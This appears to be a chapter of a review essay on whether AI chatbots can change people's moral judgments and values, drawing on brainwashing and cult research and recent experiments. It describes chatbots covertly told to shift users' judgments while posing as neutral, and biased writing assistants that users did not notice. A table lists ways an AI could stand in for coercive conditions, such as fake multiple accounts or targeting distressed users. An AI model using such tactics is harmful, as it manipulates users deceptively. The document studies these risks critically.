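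The Spectator (1984) gives the main result of Eileen Barker's study of recruitment to the Unification Church in a review of her book. Of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Another study of the church, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed people through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% of those who had started eventually joined. The people who joined believed in the church's teachings no more than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

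The workshops lost nine in ten of their targets within days, so their technique was not irresistible. Still, 4% is a high rate of entry into full-time religious life after a weekend, and it would be more than enough for a persuader who could talk to millions of people. It is hard to tell how much of it the workshops caused. Everyone there had volunteered, and some were probably looking for a cause or a community and would have found another one. Those who stayed also had far more than two days of contact with the church.

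### The dispute over cults

The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied returning prisoners from Korea with Schein, became the best-known defender of the view that cults brainwash their members. In *The process of brainwashing*, she describes brainwashing as the exploitative manipulation of one person by another and treats "thought reform" and "coercive persuasion" as names for the same process. On this view, a group can brainwash people without confining them. It can draw them in with friendship, hide its aims, and increase its demands so gradually that they never notice how much they have changed. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued that cult programmes could be more powerful than the Chinese ones because they attacked a person's sense of self more directly than their political opinions.

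In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, known as DIMPAC. In its report, the task force condemned the recruitment methods of groups that it called cults. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility declined to accept the report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. It rejected only the report, though opponents of the brainwashing theory have often presented the decision as a rejection of the theory. Three years later, a federal court in California refused to admit Singer's testimony about thought reform in cults. Singer and Ofshe unsuccessfully sued the association and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them.

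Barker's case against the brainwashing theory rests mainly on the people who leave. If the same workshop fails with nine in ten guests, something about the tenth must help explain why that person joined. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reviews brainwashing alongside other explanations for joining, including what pushes people away from the wider society and what attracts them to a movement. Barker (2011) argues that the methods of social science give more reliable information about such groups than the media or even personal experience. This matters because much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, who had reasons to attribute their past choices to someone else.

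The psychologist Dick Anthony argued that the research Singer cited, by Lifton and Schein, did not support the theory. Their studies had found few converts even among prisoners, and those few had often been receptive to begin with. The sociologist Thomas Robbins, who often wrote with Anthony, objected that the term "brainwashing" turned a dislike of unpopular religions into a medical diagnosis, which people then used to justify abducting adults from groups they had chosen to join.

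Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who had studied communes for decades, replied that Barker's figures measured the wrong thing. In his view, brainwashing explains why some members find it so hard to leave, and has little to do with recruitment. If a group changes how its members see themselves and becomes their only source of friendship, work and meaning, they lose a great deal by leaving. The group needs to do this only to a small core of devoted members, so a high drop-out rate among weekend guests is not evidence against brainwashing.

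Zablocki seems right that the drop-out figures do not show what happens to long-term members. But the process he describes takes place in a closed community over a long time, so his defence gives little support to fears about a ten-minute conversation. Singer's version, in which friendliness and deception replace force, is closer to Armstrong's scenario, but it is also the version that Barker's figures most undermine.

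### The same conditions in a short chat

Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes experiences hardly any of the conditions that prisoners and cult members did. A more capable AI might be able to make up for some of the missing conditions.

| Condition | In the Chinese prisons | In a ten-minute chat | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Prisoners could not leave for years | The user can close the window | Being interesting enough that the user stays |
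| Exhaustion | Lost sleep, cold, hunger, chains | None | Reaching people who are already tired or distressed |
| Group pressure | Cellmates all took the same view | One voice | Several AI accounts posing as different people |
| Control of information | Only approved news and selected mail | The user can check claims elsewhere | Becoming the user's main source of information |
| Tailoring | Judges tried accusations until some stuck | Possible from the first message | Knowledge of the user's history and worries |
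| Time | Often three to five years | Ten minutes | Daily conversations over months |
| Support afterwards | Friendly cellmates and study groups | The user's own friends and family | The AI itself, if the user keeps coming back |

Schein and colleagues treat coercion as a matter of degree and leave aside whether it is wrong. They point out that even a salesman has some hold over a customer, because it is rude to walk away mid-sentence. A chatbot has less hold, since most people can end a chat without embarrassment.

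An AI's clearest advantage is its ability to tailor what it says to the person. The judges had to guess at a prisoner's sore points, often in a foreign language, and kept up the accusations for months. A chatbot that speaks the user's language fluently and remembers their earlier conversations could begin with the right question. Its pleasant manner need not be a handicap. Schein and colleagues thought that judges who calmly invited prisoners to examine their consciences had more effect than those who shouted, because shouting made people hostile.

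Patience and repeated contact could also replace some of the pressure, but they take time. An AI that needs several months of daily conversations to change someone's values may be a serious danger, but it would not be doing what Armstrong describes.

Ten minutes might be enough for someone who is already "unfrozen", meaning that they already have a motive to change. Schein and colleagues mention that Alcoholics Anonymous took only people who were desperate and dissatisfied with themselves, so it did not have to create that motive. If Nadia's partner had just left her because of her long hours, she might be ready to rethink her ambition, and one good conversation could show her what else to live for. An AI that talked to many people would meet some of them at such moments, but it would have to wait for a crisis, and most people are not in crisis on most days.

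Refreezing, or making a change last, is the harder problem for a brief persuader. The preacher Billy Graham could move people in a single evening, but an informal survey after his New York crusade found that, of those who had come forward to convert, only those who then became part of a local church kept their faith. Similarly, the converted prisoners who kept their new views were those who found like-minded people after their release. This record contains no case in which a short conversation with a stranger produced a deep and lasting change of values in someone who then went back to an unchanged life.

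### What human failures cannot rule out

The record covers only what people have tried. The interrogators were ordinary officials, some of them incompetent, who were trying to convert prisoners to a foreign doctrine. The Unification Church asked its guests to accept a new messiah. Neither group ran controlled trials to see which methods worked, and neither could adjust every sentence to a listener's reactions. Their failures are weak evidence about how well a far more capable persuader would do.

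Some of these obstacles look like problems of skill. A better persuader would avoid the blunders that immunised the missionary, and might find in minutes the doubt that cellmates took months to uncover. It is less clear that skill can replace support afterwards, because the conversation is over by then. An AI would have to either leave the person with reasons that withstand the objections of everyone who knew them before, perhaps by getting them to work out the reasons themselves, or remain part of their life, as chatbots already do for the heavy users who are reported to have changed their lives after months of conversation.

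## Experiments with chatbots instructed to change moral judgments

Researchers can have a chatbot hold much the same conversation with hundreds of people while varying one detail at a time, which they could never do with interrogators or preachers. They began experimenting with chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the first experiments, people only read a piece of moral advice. In two papers from April 2026, they talked to a *directed chatbot*, one that researchers had instructed to move the user towards a set position or moral principle. Nearly all of these studies measure moral judgments, even when a paper's title mentions values.

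### Advice on the trolley problem

The early experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. In the switch version, pulling a lever sends the trolley down a side track, where it kills one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the stranger.

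Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in different words whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to Americans before asking for their own judgment. Participants' judgments followed the advice in both versions of the trolley dilemma tested. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to "a moral advisor" made almost no difference. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made also leaned towards whichever advice they had read, so at least some of them must have been wrong about this.

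*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes a second experiment, with 1,269 people, in which some of the answers gave only a verdict and no arguments. When ChatGPT gave reasons for pushing the stranger, 70% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it gave reasons against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the arguments added no measurable effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who face a choice between two bad outcomes welcome any advice that gets them out of the dilemma.

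If that is right, these large differences are weak evidence about persuasion. Participants had not formed a judgment of their own before they read the advice, and nobody asked them again later. Both experiments also excluded everyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first experiment, this removed 59% of the sample. Those who remained had presumably paid more attention to the advice than most people would.

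A Japanese follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), reproduced only part of the result. It added a group that received no advice. ChatGPT's advice changed judgments about the switch version, but on the bridge version, where the effects on Americans had been large, judgments did not differ significantly among people who read advice in favour, advice against, or none. Ikeda suspects that judgments based on strong negative emotions resist advice. Comparisons with the no-advice group are imperfect because that group had answered in a separate, earlier survey.

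Advice might also have less effect on people who have already committed themselves to an answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 Japanese adults, 74 of them aged 65 or over, to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and had them read aloud a counterargument from a recorded ChatGPT session. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch version and 37% on the bridge version. People who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

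Since there was no control group, some of these reversals may have happened by chance. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gives an idea of how many to expect. The researchers asked 288 people to judge six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart, without trying to persuade them. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. Most of these changes were probably noise, because people who changed a rating once were more likely to change it again a week later, and few said they had reconsidered.

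Ratings given minutes apart should agree more closely than that, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the reversals that Tamura and colleagues found. Experimenter demand is a bigger worry, because the participants had just read out an argument against their own answer at the request of an experimenter who knew their answer. The scale also had no midpoint, so a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal.

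### Five minutes about someone else's wrongdoing

Teng and colleagues replaced the prepared text with a live conversation. Their 53 participants were mostly students in their early twenties in Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, participants read about a questionable act, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, each from 1 to 9, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The conversations were in Chinese, and the experimenter made clear that he or she did not understand Chinese, so participants had little reason to worry about the experimenter's opinion of them.

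In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the participant's first rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and the direction was random for ratings of exactly 5. The instructions described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It was supposed to bring up considerations such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the possibility of undoing the damage to make people more lenient, and foreseeable harm and the alternatives the wrongdoer had ignored to make them stricter. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing its direction or asking anyone to change a rating. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

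Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same eight acts again online. The average ratings of immorality were:

| Rounds | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control, neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

So the chatbot seems to have lowered high ratings by half a point and raised low ones by a point and a quarter. People it pushed towards leniency still considered the acts clearly immoral. The figures for strictness are less certain, because only 26 people who gave low first ratings in the persuasion rounds returned for the follow-up.

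Teng and colleagues report much larger effects than these averages suggest, with *d* between 0.74 and 1.58 right after the conversation and as high as 2.27 two weeks later. These figures are probably a mistake. For strictness, the average rating had risen by 1.48 points at the follow-up, with a reported *d* of 2.27 and a p-value of 0.008. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if only chance were at work. If 26 people had changed by an average of 2.27 standard deviations, the p-value would be less than one in a million. But suppose that 2.27 is the standard deviation of the individual changes. The effect is then

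$$\frac{1.48}{2.27} \approx 0.65$$

and the p-value comes out at 0.008, as reported. The same reading fits the other figures closely. If we divide by the spread of the ratings instead, as is usual, *d* is about 0.6 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness right after the conversation, and about 0.7 and 0.95 two weeks later.

This also removes most of the support for the abstract's claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The published *d* values rose mainly because participants' individual changes became more varied. The average ratings moved slightly further in the intended direction, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not significant for either leniency or strictness.

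### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, because the direction of persuasion depended on their first rating. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle by chance when people rate a second time, so regression to the mean could explain some of the measured change.

The study's main measure of persuasion makes this problem worse. It divides each change by the first rating, but sets the sign of the change differently in the two conditions. Suppose a participant rates an act 8 and then, for no reason, 7. In a persuasion round, this counts as +0.125 if the chatbot was instructed to lower the rating. In a control round, the same change counts as −0.125. High ratings that fall and low ratings that rise both add to the persuasion score, whereas in the control rounds they partly cancel out. The measure could therefore show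 a difference between the conditions even if the chatbot had no effect.

Every participant went through both conditions. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that such designs limit regression to the mean as a problem because it should affect both conditions alike. But here the researchers split the persuasion rounds by whether the first rating was high or low and, in the main analysis, averaged all the control rounds together.

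Drift in the ratings could account for much of the follow-up result. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between dilemma ratings collected one week apart. If the ratings in Hong Kong were as stable over two weeks, they would on average move about a third of the way back to the overall mean, which was about 6.1 for first ratings. Ratings that started at 7.48 would then fall by about 0.5 points, and ratings that started at 3.19 would rise by about 1.0. The actual changes after two weeks were 0.67 and 1.48. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from different scenarios and mostly British participants.

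Teng and colleagues address the objection in their supplement by splitting the control ratings in the same way. Right after the conversation, ratings had changed in the persuasion rounds but not in the matched control rounds, so the immediate effect is probably not regression to the mean. For leniency, however, the comparison was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The follow-up results are more doubtful. Between the second and third ratings, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the persuaded ratings stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap the chatbot had created was narrowing. Testing whether any of that gap remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the third in both conditions. The reported tests with matched controls cover only the changes from the first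 rating to the second and from the second to the third.

We also can't be sure that the hidden instruction caused the immediate effect. People in the persuasion rounds spent five minutes thinking about the act, while people in the control rounds thought about pets. Anyone who reconsiders an extreme judgment may think of reasons for the other side, and Rahman and colleagues found that value priorities shifted even after conversations with chatbots that recommended nothing. It would help to compare the directed chatbot with one that discusses the same act without trying to change people's judgments, or to have the directed chatbot sometimes push people toward more extreme judgments.

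The results for punishment suggest that any effect was narrow. If participants had come to care more about fairness or less about discipline, we would expect the amount of punishment they wanted to change too. The overall measure showed a modest shift in punishment right after the conversation, but the shift was gone at the two-week follow-up. Pushing for leniency had no significant effect at either point, and pushing for strictness had one only at the follow-up, when the average punishment had risen from 3.23 to 4.25. The researchers point out that their instructions targeted immorality, not punishment. This is a reasonable explanation, but it fits a change in how people rated particular acts better than the change in "core moral values" that the paper describes.

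The claim that participants were unaware of the influence also goes beyond the evidence. Teng and colleagues infer it from participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it. The paper doesn't report asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. The first trolley experiment tested awareness more directly by asking people whether they would have judged the same way without the advice. Whether the hidden instruction was manipulative doesn't depend only on whether anyone noticed it.

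### Twenty dilemmas with a rule-based or outcome-based chatbot

The other experiments from April 2026 avoid several of these problems because participants were randomly assigned the direction in which they were pushed. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they achieve. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they add to overall well-being.

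In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then gave a final answer. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, since neither chatbot's direction depended on people's first answers. And since everyone discussed all the dilemmas, merely thinking about them cannot explain a difference between the groups.

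The treatment was more like a series of short talks than a single brief chat, with the chatbot applying the same principle to one case after another. Participants had 6,106 exchanges in total, or about 49 per person and two to three per dilemma.

Counting how often people accept harm would not show which principle they follow. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may hold a firm rule against killing, or may just not care much about saving the other five. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, therefore used process dissociation, a method from memory research, to compare answers to two versions of each dilemma.

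Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, illustrate incongruent and congruent dilemmas with two versions of a car accident. In the *incongruent* version, a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can only avoid them by swerving into an old woman. Swerving breaks the rule against harming people but saves more lives. In the *congruent* version, swerving would hit a group of children, so it is wrong by either standard.

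The method assumes that people reach their answers in one of three ways. With probability *U*, they decide by outcomes. If they don't, then with probability *D* they follow the rule against causing harm. If they do neither, they accept the harm. In a congruent dilemma, both outcomes and the rule lead them to reject the harm:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

In an incongruent dilemma, people who decide by outcomes accept the harm, so only the rule leads to rejection:

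$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})$$

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

Suppose Nadia rejects the harm in 8 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. After talking to the outcome-based chatbot, she rejects the harm in 9 congruent dilemmas and 3 incongruent ones. Her *U* doubles to 0.6, while her *D* hardly changes, at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. She now accepts harm more often when it saves more people and less often when it doesn't. If she had instead become more willing to accept harm in both kinds of dilemma, rejecting it in 6 congruent and 3 incongruent ones, her *U* would still be 0.3 but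 her *D* would have dropped to 0.43.

*D* can't be calculated for someone who rejects every congruent harm and no incongruent one, because *U* is then 1 and the denominator of *D* is zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from the first experiment and four from the second. Any of these people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot may have been among those it influenced most.

The table gives the average scores in the first experiment. The scores are standardised values rather than probabilities, so they can be negative.

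| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | *D* (rules) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | *U* (outcomes) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | *D* (rules) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | *U* (outcomes) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the rule score and *d* = 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A difference of 0.73 means that about 77% of the people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot would score above the other group's average on the outcome score. These effects are large by the standards of social psychology. Both teams used older models than the ones people talk to today.

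Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the effect on rules fades while the effect on outcomes is stable, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Between the second and third measurements, the rule score fell by 0.23 and the outcome score by 0.16. Only the decline in the rule score was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two declines differ.

### Changed principles or remembered answers

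Because the shifts lasted two weeks, Lyu and colleagues argue that participants had internalised the chatbots' reasoning and were not just going along with it. Politeness does seem unlikely to affect answers given two weeks later with no chatbot present. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who had decided, after a discussion, that it would be wrong to swerve into the old woman might recognise the story and repeat their answer without having changed their mind about rules in general.

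People who simply remembered the chatbot's answers could appear to have changed their principles. The outcome-based chatbot argued for harm that saved more people and against harm that did not, so anyone who copied its conclusions would get a higher *U* without reasoning that way themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognise the scenarios, but this would be a weak precaution after a discussion of each one. A more informative test would have people discuss ten of the dilemmas and then answer ten they had never seen. If their scores shifted as much on the new ones, remembering the chatbot's answers could not explain the shift.

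The scores can also change without a change in people's moral principles. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered *U* but not *D*, and that an exercise meant to increase empathy raised *D* but not *U*. This suggests that the scores partly depend on a person's state of mind at the time. Ludwig and colleagues add that a high score doesn't imply an explicit commitment to a moral philosophy, and that the meaning of *D* is less clear than that of *U*. *D* may reflect aversion to harmful acts, conscious moral rules, or both.

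Still, the change in these scores is better evidence of a general change than a shift in ratings of a teacher with a ruler, because the scores combine answers across many situations and the direction of the change depended on the chatbot. But the scores do not measure values in Schwartz's sense. Someone could give more weight to outcomes when lives are at stake and keep the same value priorities in the rest of their life.

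### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the change carried over to new cases. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with either the rule-based chatbot or the outcome-based one, or to answer them alone. Compared with people who answered alone, those who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores (*d* = 0.77) and lower outcome scores (*d* = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores (*d* = 0.67) and had no significant effect on rule scores.

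All participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and restrictions on gun ownership. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it. The dilemma discussions were not about these policies, so a difference in these ratings would be harder to explain by memory of the discussions.

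The researchers report that the rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, which in turn reduced their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The significant reductions in agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot on any policy. They had expected this, reasoning that people who focus on consequences may still disagree about what the consequences will be.

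These figures come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the effect of the chatbot on the rule score. The average score was 0.45 in the rule-based group and −0.18 among people who answered alone, so the effect was 0.63. The second is how strongly the rule score predicts opposition to a policy among people in the same group. For abortion, the product was −0.52, so the second number must have been about −0.8:

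$$0.63 \times (-0.8) \approx -0.5$$

Random assignment supports reading the first number as a causal effect, but the second is only a correlation. Conway and Gawronski found that more religious people tend to have higher rule scores, and religious Americans are also more likely to oppose abortion. The second number could therefore be negative even if raising someone's rule score had no effect on their view of abortion. The product would then be negative too, and the analysis would seem to show that the chatbot had changed people's political views.

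A simpler comparison would avoid this problem by checking whether the people who talked to the rule-based chatbot rated the policies lower than the people who answered alone. The paper's conclusions rest on the indirect effects, and the full results are in a supplement rather than the main text. If the two groups rated the policies about the same, the claim that the chatbot reshaped political judgments would be hard to defend, whatever the mediation analysis showed.

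The direction of the results is also odd. The rule-based chatbot supposedly turned people against torture and the death penalty, as one might expect, but also against abortion rights, gun restrictions and quarantines, which few people would oppose together on principle. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to omission bias. People who worry about breaking moral rules may find it safer to leave existing policies alone than to help change them.

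That is plausible, but the effect could also be more superficial. Tamura and colleagues mention research in which answers to moral dilemmas partly reflected a general preference for doing nothing. A chatbot that strengthened this preference would raise the rule score without giving anyone new principles. Someone who has just spent a session judging one proposed act after another inappropriate may also keep saying no when asked about policies. The participants rated the policies only once, straight after the dilemmas. If they had rated them before the discussions and again two weeks later, we could better tell a lasting change of outlook from a temporary reluctance to approve of anything.

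## Experiments with chatbots that were not told to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice want help thinking something through, and they use an ordinary commercial model with no hidden instructions to make them stricter or more lenient. If these conversations also change what people care about, they could push millions of users in the same direction without anyone intending it.

Rahman and colleagues tested this with *non-directive chatbots*, which help users think without recommending an answer. Their experiment is more directly relevant to Armstrong's question than the others because it measures value priorities rather than opinions or moral judgments.

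### Advice for three strangers

The 200 American participants each read three dilemmas from Reddit. After each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster and filled in a 19-portrait section of Schwartz's questionnaire. One dilemma was much like Nadia's. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away, although he paid half the rent at home and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. In all three, personal values favour one choice and social values the other.

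Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 per model. The models were all told to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Their instructions were identical and named no values. Every chat began with the same prewritten question about what was worth considering, so that the chatbot could not start by agreeing with the participant's existing view. Participants then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

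The other 50 participants read a text of about 350 words that the researchers had assembled from the three models' output. The text only restated considerations from the post. In the third round, all participants wrote advice about a new dilemma without AI. The order of the dilemmas and questionnaire sections varied between participants, so differences between the dilemmas or sections should not produce a difference between the groups.

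### Scoring one person's values

The main outcome, personal focus, sets a person's personal values against their social ones. Each section of the questionnaire has four portraits for openness to change (OC), three for self-enhancement (SE), and five each for conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). The formula weights the four groups accordingly:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

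Suppose that before the chat Nadia's average ratings are 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her score is

$$\frac{4 \times 4.5 + 3 \times 3.5}{7} - \frac{5 \times 4 + 5 \times 5}{10} \approx 4.07 - 4.50 = -0.43$$

The negative score means that she puts social values slightly ahead of personal ones. This is typical of the participants, whose group averages started between −0.29 and −0.47. If the chat raised her average for self-enhancement from 3.5 to 4.5 and changed nothing else, her score would rise by 0.43 to zero. She would only have to mark each of the three self-enhancement portraits one box higher.

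### A shift that faded within one task

Right after the chat, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. In standard deviations, these shifts were *d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Researchers have achieved shifts of about this size without AI when they deliberately promoted particular values. The differences between the three models were small enough to be due to chance.

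Self-enhancement contributed most to the shift. After correction for each person's average rating, it rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Three of the seven personal portraits measure self-enhancement, so this rise accounts for about 0.23 to 0.25 points of the shift, or between half and four fifths of it, depending on the model. Participants came to care at most slightly less about other people. Their corrected scores for self-transcendence fell mainly because their average rating of all the portraits had risen, and their uncorrected ratings fell by at most 0.2 points.

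Two findings suggest that the shift was more than an artefact of the questionnaire. First, related values moved together, as they should when priorities really change. Relative to the average change, each group of values rose about as much as the opposite group on Schwartz's circle fell, and this coordinated movement made up at least 99% of the average change in each chatbot group. A rise in self-enhancement alone would have fitted the pattern less well. Second, experimenter demand is a less likely explanation because people who want to please a researcher might exaggerate their kindness, but they have little reason to exaggerate their interest in success and power. Still, three portraits per round provide limited evidence about self-enhancement.

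One task later, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. But the chatbot groups' scores did not fall all the way back to their starting levels. They fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third rounds, while the control group's score rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the control group's rise. Perhaps facing several dilemmas in a row about whether to put oneself first gradually makes anyone more sympathetic to doing so, and the chats only sped this up.

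The estimates for the third round are also imprecise. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, so a modest effect could have remained undetected. But the results provide no evidence that anyone's values changed for longer than it took to deal with one dilemma.

This could still matter if the dilemma is important. If Nadia accepts the job while the chat is fresh in her mind, she will have moved to another city by the time her priorities are back to normal.

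### Moving together without becoming alike

People's values can all move in the same direction without becoming more similar. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the participants' profiles had converged on a common ranking of values, and the advice participants wrote did not become more alike either. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that chatbots will give everybody the same values, but the test was not very sensitive. It could reliably detect only changes of at least 23 degrees in the spread of directions, about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring groups of values on the circle.

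By the third round, people who had chatted did differ less than before in how sharply they ranked some values above others. It is unclear why this change appeared only after the average shift had faded.

### What else could explain the shift

People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round than people who read the text. They may have changed their priorities because they thought about the dilemma for longer, and talking it over with a friend or making notes might have had the same effect. The chats could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text contained only points already in the post. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of hearing new considerations.

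The control group read AI-written text too, so the study also doesn't show how much AI affected people overall. The total effect of a chat would be larger than the reported one if the fixed text itself made people slightly more focused on personal values, and smaller if it made them more focused on social values.

The participants had nothing at stake in the strangers' dilemmas. Rahman and colleagues suspect that people would talk longer and disclose more about a dilemma of their own, which could make the influence larger or more persistent. The influence could also be smaller, because someone who has spent months arguing with a partner about moving probably has firmer priorities than someone who read about the problem two minutes ago.

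All of the evidence about values is self-reported. The researchers collected 600 pieces of advice but did not score which choice each one recommended, so we don't know whether people who had chatted were more likely to tell the stranger to take the job. If they were not, it would be hard to argue that the shift in their ratings mattered much.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Chatbots can also influence people by writing text that favours one side, even if they never argue with the user. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to take that side in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they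 held that opinion.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others followed this with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. For some, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of testing as they typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without help. The roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion also shifted. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

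In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, but the control group's did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

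The researchers expected warnings to help, as they often do against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before the task and others straight after it, but neither group's views shifted any less. This may be because people given a general warning still don't know which of their thoughts came from the assistant. Someone who knows that the suggestions favour fracking may reject the most blatant ones but still build an essay around the topics the assistant raised.

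The researchers measured only short-term effects on attitudes. Someone might become more favorable to the death penalty because the suggestions mentioned deterrence, without giving more weight to security in the rest of their life.

### Partisan chatbots and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave people a task in which they had to trade several public goods off against each other. Their 299 participants, half Republicans and half Democrats, played a mayor who divides money among four departments. Each participant submitted a first budget to a chatbot, received feedback, discussed it, and then submitted a final budget. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants did not know which version they had. The largest changes came from people who talked to a chatbot of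 the opposite leaning:

| Department | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
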